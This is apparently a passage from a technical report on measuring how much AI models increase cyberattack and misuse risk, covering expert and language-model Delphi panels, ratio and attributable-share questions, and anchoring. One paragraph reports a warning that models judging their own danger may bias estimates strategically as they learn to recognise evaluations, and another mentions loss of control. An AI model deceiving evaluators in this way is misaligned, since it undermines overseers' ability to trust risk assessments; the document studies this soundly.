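In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later examined the individual numbers by repeating SaferAI's human study with panels of language models. They used GPT-5.1 for one panel and Claude Opus 4.1 for another, with each model playing five security professionals. A language model mediator summarised the anonymous answers between two rounds. The GPT-5.1 panel cost $11 and took 11 minutes, while SaferAI's human experts needed weeks or months.

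Lorenz and Fritz first tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average score. The panelists' ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The test also used existing AI agents, whose scores are much better documented than the number of attacks a future model might cause.

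In the ransomware study, both panels stayed close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The table shows the final medians for an AI that could solve the hardest task:

| | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attacks per year, relative to the baseline | 1 | 6 | 4.2 | 79 |

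Switching from GPT-5.1 to Claude Opus 4.1 increases the implied number of attacks about 19-fold, though this is only a rough guide because the last row multiplies medians. Both panels mentioned the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement, but disagreed about how much growth those limits would allow. The direction of the error is also hard to predict. SaferAI's simulated experts, which ran on another Claude model, gave lower quantities than the human panel, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher ones. Analysts therefore cannot correct simulated estimates by multiplying them all by the same number.

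Giving one model several roles produces little independent opinion. In the first round, estimates from different professionals played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same professional played by different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between professionals fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Panels run on different models can therefore each reach near-agreement on different answers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models.

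They also found that a simple misunderstanding produced negative uplift. SaferAI's information sheet gave a baseline in which 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The question was about the average ransom across successful attacks. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay. In each of the two language-model panels, four of the five panelists included the victims who pay nothing, so they started from $165,000 (30% of $550,000).

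The GPT-5.1 panel's median ransom estimate for the least capable AI was $180,000, compared with a baseline of $550,000. Comparing these figures would make it seem that AI cuts ransoms by two thirds, even though most panelists had raised the figure they started from. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified that the question was about victims who pay, every panelist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

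Discussion between the rounds did not correct the mistake. One Claude Opus 4.1 panelist had understood the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that this was unusually high, the panelist lowered its answer to $275,000. SaferAI's simulated experts had also given low ransom amounts in the large-company model and cited friction as the reason. Lorenz and Fritz did not repeat that model, so it is unclear whether the same ambiguity contributed.

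Using language models to judge the danger of language models is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that models' estimates may become biased, even strategically, as the models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations. This bias would be hard to detect for attacks that have never happened. The researchers favour combining simulated estimates with human oversight and checking them against real data where possible.

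### Whether one estimator for both worlds would help

If the same panel estimated both worlds, a misreading that affected both answers equally would cancel in the ratio. The ransom data allow a rough test. The table uses the first-round medians, and divides the answers to the ambiguous question first by the official baseline and then by the $165,000 that most panelists started from:

| | GPT-5.1, least capable AI | GPT-5.1, most capable AI | Opus 4.1, least capable AI | Opus 4.1, most capable AI |
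|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question, divided by $550,000 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| Ambiguous question, divided by $165,000 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 3.5 |
| Clear question, divided by $550,000 | 1.05 | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.82 |

For GPT-5.1, using the panel's own starting point gives ratios close to those from the clear question, even though the dollar amounts are only about a third as large. The differences are still wrong. With the least capable AI, the difference is $15,000 under the misreading and $25,000 with the clear question. For Claude Opus 4.1 and the most capable AI, even the ratio is nearly twice as high as it should be. A misreading cancels out of the ratio only if the estimator scales both answers in proportion, which this panel didn't do.

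Using one estimator for both numbers also has drawbacks. A panel that guessed both without the records would ignore the best evidence about the baseline, and any error about how much AI helps would remain. It would be better to show the panel the records, then ask for its own baseline value and range in the same session and format as the with-AI values. For the small-business model, this would add ten estimates per round to the existing 50.

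An even more direct check would be to ask the panel about an AI that cannot solve even the easiest task. SaferAI defines that as the baseline world, so any gap between the panel's answers and the baseline would measure the mismatch between panel and modellers. The gap could be large, judging by the human panel's first-round answers. For an AI that could solve only the easiest task, the experts' average answers were 22 criminal groups and 354 attempts each, compared with baselines of 10 and 200, which together imply nearly four times as many attacks. The experts may have believed that even a weak AI helps that much, or that the baseline was too low. If they had given the same two numbers for an AI that solved nothing, none of that fourfold increase would be uplift.

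## Asking experts for the ratio

Asking SaferAI's panel about relative change would remove some of the confusion about baselines. The invented expert who expects two criminal groups to become three would answer 1.5 instead of 3, and the modellers could multiply their own baseline of 10 by that ratio to get 15.

Using the ratio this way assumes that AI's effect is proportional to the baseline. If AI helps existing groups split or attract imitators, a larger baseline means more new groups, and 15 is reasonable. If AI makes only one particular new group possible, the modellers should add one to their ten, and would need to ask experts for the change in the number of groups instead of the ratio.

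### One answer in place of two

A ratio that an analyst gets by dividing two estimates contains the errors of both, apart from whatever cancels because of shared factors. An expert who states the ratio outright can make only one error. Suppose each probability has an error factor of F, and the errors in their logarithms have a correlation of c. The error factor of the computed ratio is then

F^√(2(1 − c))

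If F is 10, the computed ratio has an error factor of 26 when the errors are independent, 10 when their correlation is 0.5, and 2.8 when it is 0.9. Asking for the ratio directly is an improvement only if the answer has a smaller error factor. This is easy to achieve when the two probabilities come from different people, but hard when the same expert gives both in one sitting. Asking directly also doesn't help if the expert answers by mentally estimating the two probabilities and dividing them.

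SaferAI's cyber models use computed ratios, but medical researchers sometimes ask experts for the relative effect directly. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* concerns a scheme in which pharmacists helped to reduce medication errors. Before the results were public, the researchers gave experts the estimated baseline rate of each kind of error and asked by what percentage it would rise or fall, with a 95% range. The experts stated the direction of the change separately, so the researchers could check the answers for consistency.

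Two features of that form would cause trouble in an uplift survey. Experts were told that the trial was designed to detect a 50% reduction in the group with pharmacists, which could easily bias their guesses towards 50%. The scale for increases also stopped at 100%, so they could not predict more than a doubling. The wording needs care too. "How many times as likely" is clearer than "times more likely", because "three times more likely" can mean an R of 3 or of 4.

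### Ratios for small probabilities, odds ratios for larger ones

Ratios suit rare harms because an expert can believe that a model doubles a risk without knowing whether the risk is 0.3% or 0.03%. Rounding also distorts ratios less. In the power-grid example, rounding badly distorted D, but rounding R to the nearest tenth leaves it at 1.2.

For common events, ratios can produce impossible results. If a step in an attack already works half the time, a ratio of 3 implies a 150% chance of success. An *odds ratio* avoids this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without the model:

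odds ratio = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)]

| Baseline | With R = 3 | With an odds ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | impossible | 75% |
| 90% | impossible | 96% |

For small probabilities, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of probabilities, so odds ratios matter mainly for the individual steps of an attack, whose probabilities can be larger. Counts, such as the number of attacks per year, have no upper limit, so an ordinary ratio works for them.

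Papadopoulou, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial*, used an odds ratio to compare two drugs for a rare inflammatory disease in children. Ten specialists estimated the response rate on the standard drug, methotrexate. Instead of naming an odds ratio for the newer drug, baricitinib, they gave a final probability of 90% that it was above 1 and 70% that it was above 2. These answers imply a median odds ratio of about 3.2 if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, as the researchers assumed. An uplift panel could similarly estimate the probability that a model raises a risk at all and the probability that it at least doubles the risk.

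The researchers chose this design because they could treat the baseline and the odds ratio as independent, unlike the two response rates. This helped on the second day, when the specialists reviewed published results for baricitinib and similar drugs. They raised the odds ratio, which moved the derived estimate for baricitinib from 41% to 55%, and left their estimate for methotrexate at 23%. But these specialists had treated patients with the disease, and an earlier trial had measured a 26% response with methotrexate, whereas few uplift panels have such good evidence for their baseline.

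Odds ratios are also easy to misread. *From Effect Sizes to Clinical Probabilities* warns that they exaggerate relative effects when events are common. In the table, an odds ratio of 3 raises a step's probability of success from 50% to 75%, which is only 1.5 times as high.

### Whether people judge relative size better

In the best-known test of direct ratio questions, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group. For each pair, participants chose the more likely cause and estimated how many times as likely it was as the other.

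The students could usually pick the more common cause of death if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. When the ratio was smaller, they often picked the wrong one. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose strokes. The students were worse at estimating the ratios. Car accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average estimate was 356 times as many. The median student was wrong by an average factor of 22.5.

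To test whether absolute estimates were more accurate, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked other students for the yearly number of deaths from each cause and divided the answers. The ratios that students estimated directly were more accurate than these calculated ratios when the true ratio was at least 10, and less accurate when it was smaller. That is discouraging for asking experts to estimate uplift as a ratio, because many of the ratios at issue, including Righetti's 7, are below 10.

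The comparison may be a little unfair to direct ratios, because the students who estimated deaths were also doing a partly relative task. They received one true figure to start from, either 50,000 deaths from car accidents or 1,000 from electrocutions, and were encouraged to revise their answers until the relative sizes looked right. Students who saw the 50,000 figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than those who saw the 1,000 figure, but this shift partly cancels when one estimate is divided by another.

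It is less clear whether specialists would show the same distortions. The students overestimated dramatic causes that newspapers covered heavily, such as tornadoes, and underestimated undramatic ones, such as asthma. An uplift question compares the probability of the same harm with and without AI, so publicity about the harm affects both estimates, while publicity about AI affects only the estimate with AI. Warning people about these biases may not help. When the researchers explained them to a group and asked it to improve earlier answers, 54% of its answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% in a group that heard no explanation.

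People were better at judging the relative frequency of English words, which they encounter every day, than of causes of death. This suggests that accuracy depends on experience with the things compared, and nobody has much experience of AI-assisted catastrophes. Ratios can also be consistent with each other without being accurate. The students' average ratio for causes A and C could be predicted almost perfectly by multiplying their ratios for A and B and for B and C, even though many of the ratios were badly wrong.

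People rank risks more reliably than they estimate their sizes. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked laypeople how deadly various conditions were in four mathematically equivalent ways. The resulting death rates varied enormously with the form of the question, but the order of the conditions was similar each time and fairly close to the order in public health statistics. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which countermeasure works best. A panel's ranking of attacks by relative uplift may therefore deserve more trust than its estimate of R for any one attack.

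### Multiplying ratios along an attack

Ratios are convenient for attacks with several steps because they multiply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines two of them:

efficacy uplift = chance that an attack succeeds with AI / chance without AI

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) / (actors × attempts per actor, without AI)

Multiplying the volume uplift by the efficacy uplift gives the ratio of expected successful attacks. Multiplying that by the ratio of damage per success gives the ratio of expected harm. In the power-grid example, an increase from 20 to 24 actors gives a volume uplift of 1.2, and raising the chance of success at step two from 10% to 12% gives an efficacy uplift of 1.2, so successful attacks become 1.44 times as frequent.

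Separating the chance of success from the volume of attacks can show a defender what has changed. In SaferAI's model of data theft with bought passwords, AI did not improve the chance of success, but the volume of attacks and the total risk both rose more than in most of the other models. The number of attempts per actor was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models. However, both ratios come from separate estimates, so they have the same mismatched ranges that made some risks appear to fall.

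Efficacy uplift is itself a product of ratios when every step must work:

efficacy uplift = R(step 1) × R(step 2) × … × R(last step)

An expert could give each of these ratios directly, as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Odds ratios can't be multiplied in this way, so the analyst has to convert each one back into a probability first, which requires a baseline for every step. The analyst also needs baselines for alternative routes, because doubling the success rate of deceptive emails matters less if most attackers get in through software flaws.

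Errors multiply along with the ratios. If an attack has four steps and each ratio has an error factor of 1.5, the product has an error factor of 2.25 when the errors are independent and 5.1 when they all go in the same direction. The second case is more worrying. Jackson and colleagues note that a model good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, so an expert who overrates the model at one step is likely to overrate it at the next.

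A panel can save time by skipping steps where AI could help only a little. SaferAI does not ask about steps with a baseline of 85% or more, because raising the chance of success to 100% would multiply it by at most 1.18. Three such steps together could multiply the overall chance by up to 1.63, which is negligible compared with a tenfold increase but larger than the uplift in the grid example.

Multiplying panel averages causes a further error. Suppose one expert gives 2 for both volume and efficacy, and another gives 1 for both. The average of each is 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. But the experts' individual products are 4 and 1, which average 2.5. The analyst should multiply each expert's two numbers together before averaging across experts.

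### From the ratio back to added risk

To turn a ratio into added risk, the analyst needs the baseline:

D = p0 × (R − 1)

| Baseline | D if R = 2, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 |

If experts agree that a model doubles a risk but disagree about whether the baseline is 0.01% or 1%, their estimates of the added risk differ by a factor of 100. Comparing different harms also requires baselines. A model that makes one harm five times as likely, from 0.001% to 0.005%, adds 0.004 percentage points. In the grid example, an R of only 1.2 adds 15 times as much.

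Since the formula uses R − 1, a small error in R causes a large error in the estimated uplift when R is close to 1. An R of 1.3 is only 18% larger than an R of 1.1, but it adds three times as much risk. With a baseline of 0.30% a year and a $20 billion blackout, the added expected loss is $6 million a year if R is 1.1 and $18 million if R is 1.3. If the baseline could also be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9%, the range widens to between $2 million and $54 million.

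Splitting the work this way still lets specialists in crime or terrorism estimate p0 while people who know AI estimate R, and each group can update its part separately. But the two groups may imagine different attackers. In Righetti's model, AI doubles the danger from trained biologists but multiplies the danger from science graduates by 22. If the AI specialists are thinking mainly of graduates and the terrorism specialists mainly of biologists, multiplying their answers will greatly overstate the added risk. Both groups therefore need the same description of who attacks without AI.

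### When the baseline is close to zero

Suppose the chance of a harm with AI is 0.01% a year, and the chance without AI is either one in a million or one in ten million. The ratio R is then either 100 or 1,000, but the difference D is about 0.01 percentage points in both cases. Because the ratio mostly reflects a guess about how unlikely the harm was without AI, it is better to ask experts for p1, the chance with AI.

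If the harm is possible only with AI, p0 is zero and R is undefined. Lichtenstein and colleagues had this problem with smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. They had to leave five smallpox pairs out of every analysis that used true ratios. Their participants still answered those questions, and the students judged botulism, on average, to be 5.5 times as common a cause of death as smallpox. An expert asked "how many times as likely?" may likewise give a number when the ratio is undefined.

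*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of unskilled hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If no such hackers attempt this without AI, the baseline number of actors is zero, and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero. Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst's choice of number then determines the ratio. If p1 is 0.1%, a stand-in baseline of 0.001% makes R equal to 100, and one of 0.0001% makes it 1,000.

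When the baseline is zero, it is better to ask experts for p1, which then equals D, or to broaden the event. For instance, the event could be sabotage of the plant by anyone, since skilled state hackers might manage it without AI. Broadening the event makes the baseline nonzero but hides that a new kind of attacker has appeared. SaferAI mostly avoided the problem by leaving out combinations it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. This keeps the ratios finite but excludes the attacks for which relative uplift would be largest.

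Loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people cannot stop or correct, has no baseline for a different reason. It cannot happen in a world without AI. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control but acknowledge that the idea of a baseline applies differently there. Relative to a world without AI, the added risk equals p1. Estimating p1 is still very hard because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, loss of control has no historical analogues.

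A ratio can still be useful if both worlds being compared contain AI. Experts could estimate how many times as likely loss of control becomes when a company releases a new model alongside existing ones, or when it runs the same model without monitoring. These ratios would help rank models or safeguards, but converting them into added risk would again require an absolute estimate.

### Averaging the experts' ratios

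A panel's ratios can give very different results depending on how the analyst combines them. Here are five invented experts, with the inverse ratio, p0 / p1, in the last column:

| | p0 | p1 | R | 1 / R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert V | 0.80% | 0.40% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expert W | 0.40% | 0.40% | 1 | 1 |
| Expert X | 0.20% | 0.40% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expert Y | 0.10% | 0.40% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Expert Z | 0.01% | 0.32% | 32 | 0.03 |
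| Arithmetic mean | 0.302% | 0.384% | 7.9 | 0.76 |
| Geometric mean | 0.145% | 0.383% | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| Median | 0.20% | 0.40% | 2 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic mean of R is 7.9, which suggests that AI multiplies the risk by 7.9. The arithmetic mean of the inverses is 0.76, which suggests that the risk without AI is 76% of the risk with it, corresponding to an R of only 1.3. The same answers lead to these incompatible conclusions because a ratio of 4 raises the arithmetic mean much more than a ratio of 1/4 lowers it.

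The *geometric mean*, which an analyst finds by averaging the logarithms and converting back, treats the two alike. It gives 2.6 in one direction and 0.38, or 1/2.6, in the other. The median is also consistent here, and it is the least sensitive to extreme answers. If Expert Z said 320 instead of 32, the arithmetic mean would rise to 65.5 and the geometric mean to 4.2, but the median would stay at 2.

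Random error alone can make the arithmetic mean misleading. Suppose a model adds no risk, so the true ratio is 1, and each member of a very large panel estimates p0 and p1 separately, with independent errors and an error factor of ten. The arithmetic mean of their computed ratios would be about 7, while the geometric mean and the median would both be close to 1.

Neither of them is suitable for calculating expected harm, however. In the table, the average increase is 0.384% − 0.302% = 0.082 percentage points. Applying each summary of R to the average baseline gives

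- 2.08 points with the arithmetic mean
- 0.50 points with the geometric mean
- 0.30 points with the median.

All three are too high because the experts with the largest ratios have the smallest baselines. The correct ratio is the average p1 divided by the average p0, or 1.27. SaferAI divides averages in this way. If every expert accepts the same baseline, this ratio equals the arithmetic mean of their ratios, so the mean is correct for expected harm, even though one extreme answer can dominate it. If their baselines differ, the analyst needs each expert's baseline as well as the ratio.

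## Asking experts for the change itself

An expert who gives a ratio still has to compare a whole world with the AI model to a whole world without it. A narrower approach is to ask only about the attacks whose outcome depends on AI.

### Attacks whose outcome depends on AI

Imagine running each of 100 attempted attacks twice, once with the attacker using a certain AI model and once without it, while everything else stays the same. Every attempt falls into one of four groups:

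| | Succeeds without AI | Fails without AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with AI | 7 | 3 (u) | 10 |
| Fails with AI | 1 (h) | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The letter u stands for attempts that succeed only with AI, and h for attempts that AI hinders, for instance because the attacker runs faulty code that alerts the target. The 7 attempts that succeed either way count towards both p0 and p1, so they disappear in the subtraction:

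D = (7 + u) − (7 + h) = u − h

In the table, p0 is 8% and p1 is 10%, and the difference of 2 percentage points is 3 − 1.

Other values of u and h would give the same 8% and 10%. If AI never hinders anyone, u is 2 and h is 0. At the other extreme, u is 10 and h is 8, so AI changes the outcome of 18 attempts in 100. Even a very large randomised trial could not distinguish these cases, because each attempt happens only once, either with AI or without it. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) works out how far data can narrow the possibilities. By its formulas, a trial that found exactly 8% and 10% would fix D at 2 points but leave u anywhere from 2 to 10.

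### A question about 100 successful attacks

Most experts would struggle to estimate u directly when it is a tiny fraction of all attempts. It may be easier to think about attacks that worked: "Of 100 attacks that succeed with this model's help, how many would not have succeeded without it?" The answer is the *attributable share*, s, which equals u / p1. If AI never hinders an attack, u equals D, and so

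s = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − 1/R

R = 1 / (1 − s)

An answer of 20 gives an R of 1.25, which matches 8% and 10%. Other answers convert as follows:

| Attributable share | R |
|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 1.05 |
| 20 in 100 | 1.25 |
| 50 in 100 | 2 |
| 80 in 100 | 5 |
| 90 in 100 | 10 |
| 95 in 100 | 20 |

This form works well for small uplifts. Like a ratio, the answer does not depend on the baseline, and if an expert rounds to the nearest five, an answer of 20 still puts R between about 1.21 and 1.29. The form works poorly for large uplifts, because moving the answer from 90 to 95 doubles R, so it is better to ask for the ratio in those cases.

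The formula overstates uplift when AI sometimes hinders. In the four-group table, the correct answer is 3 out of 10, or 30 in 100. An analyst who assumes no hindrance would turn that into an R of 1.43 and a D of 3 points, when the true D is 2. The error can be much larger. Suppose a model helps 4 attempts in 100 succeed and causes 4 others to fail, so the success rate is 8% with or without it. Half the successes with AI depend on the model, so an expert can truthfully answer 50, and the formula gives an R of 2 when the true R is 1.

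A second question removes the assumption: "Of 100 attacks that would succeed without the model, how many would fail if the attackers used it?" Call this share t. In the table it is 1 out of 8, or 12.5 in 100. Both answers leave over the same 7 attempts that succeed either way, so p1 × (1 − s) equals p0 × (1 − t), and

R = (1 − t) / (1 − s) = 0.875 / 0.70 = 1.25

The first question should say "would not have succeeded" rather than "would have failed", because some attackers would never have tried without the model. In the version of the power-grid example where AI only draws in four more groups, one successful attack in six comes from a newcomer, yet an expert who counts only failures would answer zero. The question also covers only attacks that use the model. If those are 40% of all successful attacks, a share of 20 in 100 means that 8% of all successes depend on the model, and R for the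 whole risk is about 1.09. The expert also needs to know whether an attacker "without it" would still have other AI models.

### Counting the extra attacks

Anterola and colleagues estimate the change by counting additional attacks. For each of ten types of attack, they use

added harm = extra attempts × success rate of the extra attempts × damage per success

Their result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, is the $67.9 billion a year already mentioned, assuming public access. Three of the ten rows show how it comes about:

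| Type of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 80 million | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 50% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Unknown software flaws used against well-defended organisations | 2,500 | 5% | 20% | 1% | $0.06 billion |

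The last row shows an advantage of this design. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI leads less skilled people to attempt difficult attacks, and that most of them fail. With 125 extra attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the number of successes rises from 500 to about 501, while the overall success rate falls from 20% to 19.1%. A panel that estimated only the success rate with AI would report a fall, and an analyst who forgot the extra attempts would conclude that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

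But the formula leaves out attacks that would have been attempted without AI but succeed only because of it. If existing attackers gained as much as the newcomers in the six types where AI raises the success rate, the total calculated from the paper's own inputs would rise by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion. Experts who are asked about extra attempts should therefore also be asked how much AI changes the success rate of existing ones.

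The inputs are the researchers' own judgements, not answers from a panel. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs. Multiplying estimates for the separate steps gives only 8.4%, and Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the conflict. With 8.4%, the two types of attack on large companies would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion. The total would still be above $52 billion, because most of it comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware. They calculate $49.9 billion even for a model that never completed the simulated attack. Their total depends much less on the test results than on the assumption that AI adds 10% to 20% more low-skill attacks.

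The added harm still scales with the baseline, but the paper's sensitivity table shows that it depends even more on who can use the model. The figures are in billions of dollars a year, for three estimates of cybercrime without AI:

| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
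| The public, online | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| The public, with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The company's own staff | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

In the middle column, going from downloadable weights to vetted users reduces the harm more than 400-fold. This reduction comes entirely from multipliers that Anterola and colleagues chose without measurements, so the multipliers deserve more scrutiny than the baseline when deciding who should get access.

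### Time and money saved

Time is easier to measure than a small probability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses time to estimate how much risk an AI assistant with safeguards adds. Experts estimate the number of serious attempts by novices each year, the damage from a success, and how long the novices are willing to keep trying. They also estimate how the chance of success grows with time spent, both without the assistant and with a version that has no safeguards. Testers then measure how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and the calculation adds that delay to the attackers' time.

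Suppose an attack takes ten months without the assistant and six with a version without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards takes three months, the safeguarded assistant saves one month instead of four. It then raises the risk only through people who would persist for nine months but not ten.

The last step still subtracts one risk from another, but both use the same number of attempts, damage and attackers' patience, so errors in the first two cannot change the sign of the difference. The method makes strong assumptions, namely that the number of attempts is fixed, the attempts are independent, and AI affects the risk only by saving time. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant that encourages more people to try, or one whose help no amount of extra time could replace. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make them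 all conservative. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

Uplift can also be measured as a change in cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AI's main danger in cybersecurity is that it makes the expensive stages of an attack cheap. They propose tracking a "basket of cyber goods", much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of groceries. They chose seven typical kinds of attack after studying more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI for cyberattacks. To find the costliest stages, they used incident data and asked experts for the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. Testing an AI model on those stages should then yield a "cost differential score".

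In early 2025 they tried this on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. They judged that AI at the time would mostly help attackers work faster and attack more targets. That result is now dated, and it consisted mainly of solve rates, which don't directly measure the hours or dollars an attack takes.

Murray and colleagues concede that cost may offer a "simpler notion of uplift", but they prefer probability because cost mixes time, money and knowledge, which an analyst has to convert into one another. Converting cost into harm is a bigger difficulty. If AI halves the cost of an attack from $50,000 to $25,000, the number of attacks might stay the same, double or rise tenfold, depending on how many people were held back by the price. Cost is a good measure for comparing AI models or finding the stage where a defence would help most, but calculating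 D from it still requires an estimate of how attackers respond.

### Leading questions and suggested numbers

A question about how many attacks depended on AI suggests that some did. To test how such cues affect forecasts, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, asked people to predict the results of three field experiments and randomly varied the form of the question. For instance, some participants saw an example with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations and others saw one with 0.3. The forecasts were generally robust to such changes, but people who answered on a slider gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range. A slider for "extra attacks per year" that runs to 10,000 may therefore produce higher answers than one that runs to 1,000. Asking for the attributable share avoids the choice of range, because a share has natural limits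 at 0 and 100. The question about hindered attacks lets a sceptical expert report a negative effect.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, is a more serious worry, because an expert who estimates a change usually sees the baseline first. In *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China*, people who had seen a high figure for how common such diseases are gave an average estimate of 19.95%, against 9.35% for people who had seen a low one. The high figure had less effect relative to its size, possibly because participants found it hard to believe. *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, likewise found that anchors of moderate size had the strongest effect. In that experiment, made-up predictions shifted answers more than factual hints did and tended to make them more alike. If a panel has seen somebody else's forecast of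 uplift, its agreement may therefore be a result of anchoring.

*What Do You Think?*, which used expert opinion to predict who would respond to a survey, warns that anchoring may lead even experts to understate the differences between groups. In an uplift estimate, the same bias would pull p1 towards p0.

The usual reply is that a baseline differs from a random number. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* points out that deliberately giving doctors well-founded base rates can guide their judgement constructively. So an expert should pay attention to a good baseline, and the useful test is whether the estimated *change* depends on which baseline the expert saw. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* has a measure that fits this purpose:

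anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose half a panel sees a published baseline of 0.20% for the grid attack and the other half sees one of 0.45%. The first half puts the risk with AI at 0.30% and the second at 0.50%. The index is 0.63, and R is 1.5 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. An index of 1 would be ideal for estimating R, even though a high index is bad in most anchoring studies, because both groups would be multiplying the baseline they saw by the same ratio. If the index were 0, both groups would give the same risk with AI, and their values of R would differ only because their baselines did.

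The same test is worth running on simulated experts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) ran it on language models with 50 factual questions, using anchors one and a half times too high or too low. The prompts presented the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. As the title indicates, asking for several estimates instead of one does not remove bias in every case.

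Showing experts both worlds together also gives them a comparison. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one second-hand music dictionary offered more for an intact copy with 10,000 entries than for a torn one with 20,000, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. The number of entries meant little without something to compare it with. A yearly risk of 0.36% is at least as hard to judge alone, and experiments on chemical plant accidents by Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that people need comparisons to tell small risks apart. This favours asking each expert about both worlds. However, because AI is the only visible difference in the side-by-side format, experts may give it more weight than attackers would. An organiser could test for this by asking some experts only about the world with AI and others only about the world without it, then comparing the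 gap between those two groups' averages with the average gap from experts who saw both.

### Records and confidence

Critics can also object that a direct estimate of change isn't grounded in historical data, because records of attacks don't show which ones would have failed without AI. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. They expect attacks without AI to become so hard to identify that uplift may be measurable only in studies with recruited participants.

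That prospect is actually an argument for the attributable share, which needs records only from the world with AI:

D = s × p1

if AI never hinders. If police count 1,000 successful attacks in a year and 20% of them depended on AI, AI added 200, and nobody has to reconstruct a year without it. Investigators could even answer the question case by case for a random sample of closed cases, with the attacker's tools and messages in front of them.

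Comparing success rates in the records is an unsafe substitute, because attackers who use AI may be less skilled than those who don't. Suppose 10% of attackers who use AI succeed, and 8% of the others do. These rates suggest that 20 of every 100 successful attacks with AI would have failed without it. But if only 5% of the AI users would have succeeded without AI, the true figure is 50 in 100. Tian and Pearl give a correction, but it requires knowing how often the AI users would have succeeded without AI, which is what the investigators are trying to find out.

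An expert may also give a precise, confident estimate of the share of attacks that depend on AI while knowing nothing useful about it. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope compared forecasts of experimental effects by academic experts and non-experts. As a group, the experts were more accurate than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not predict greater accuracy. Confidence predicted accuracy only somewhat, and more so among non-experts. An impressive career is therefore a weak reason to trust someone's estimate of this share.

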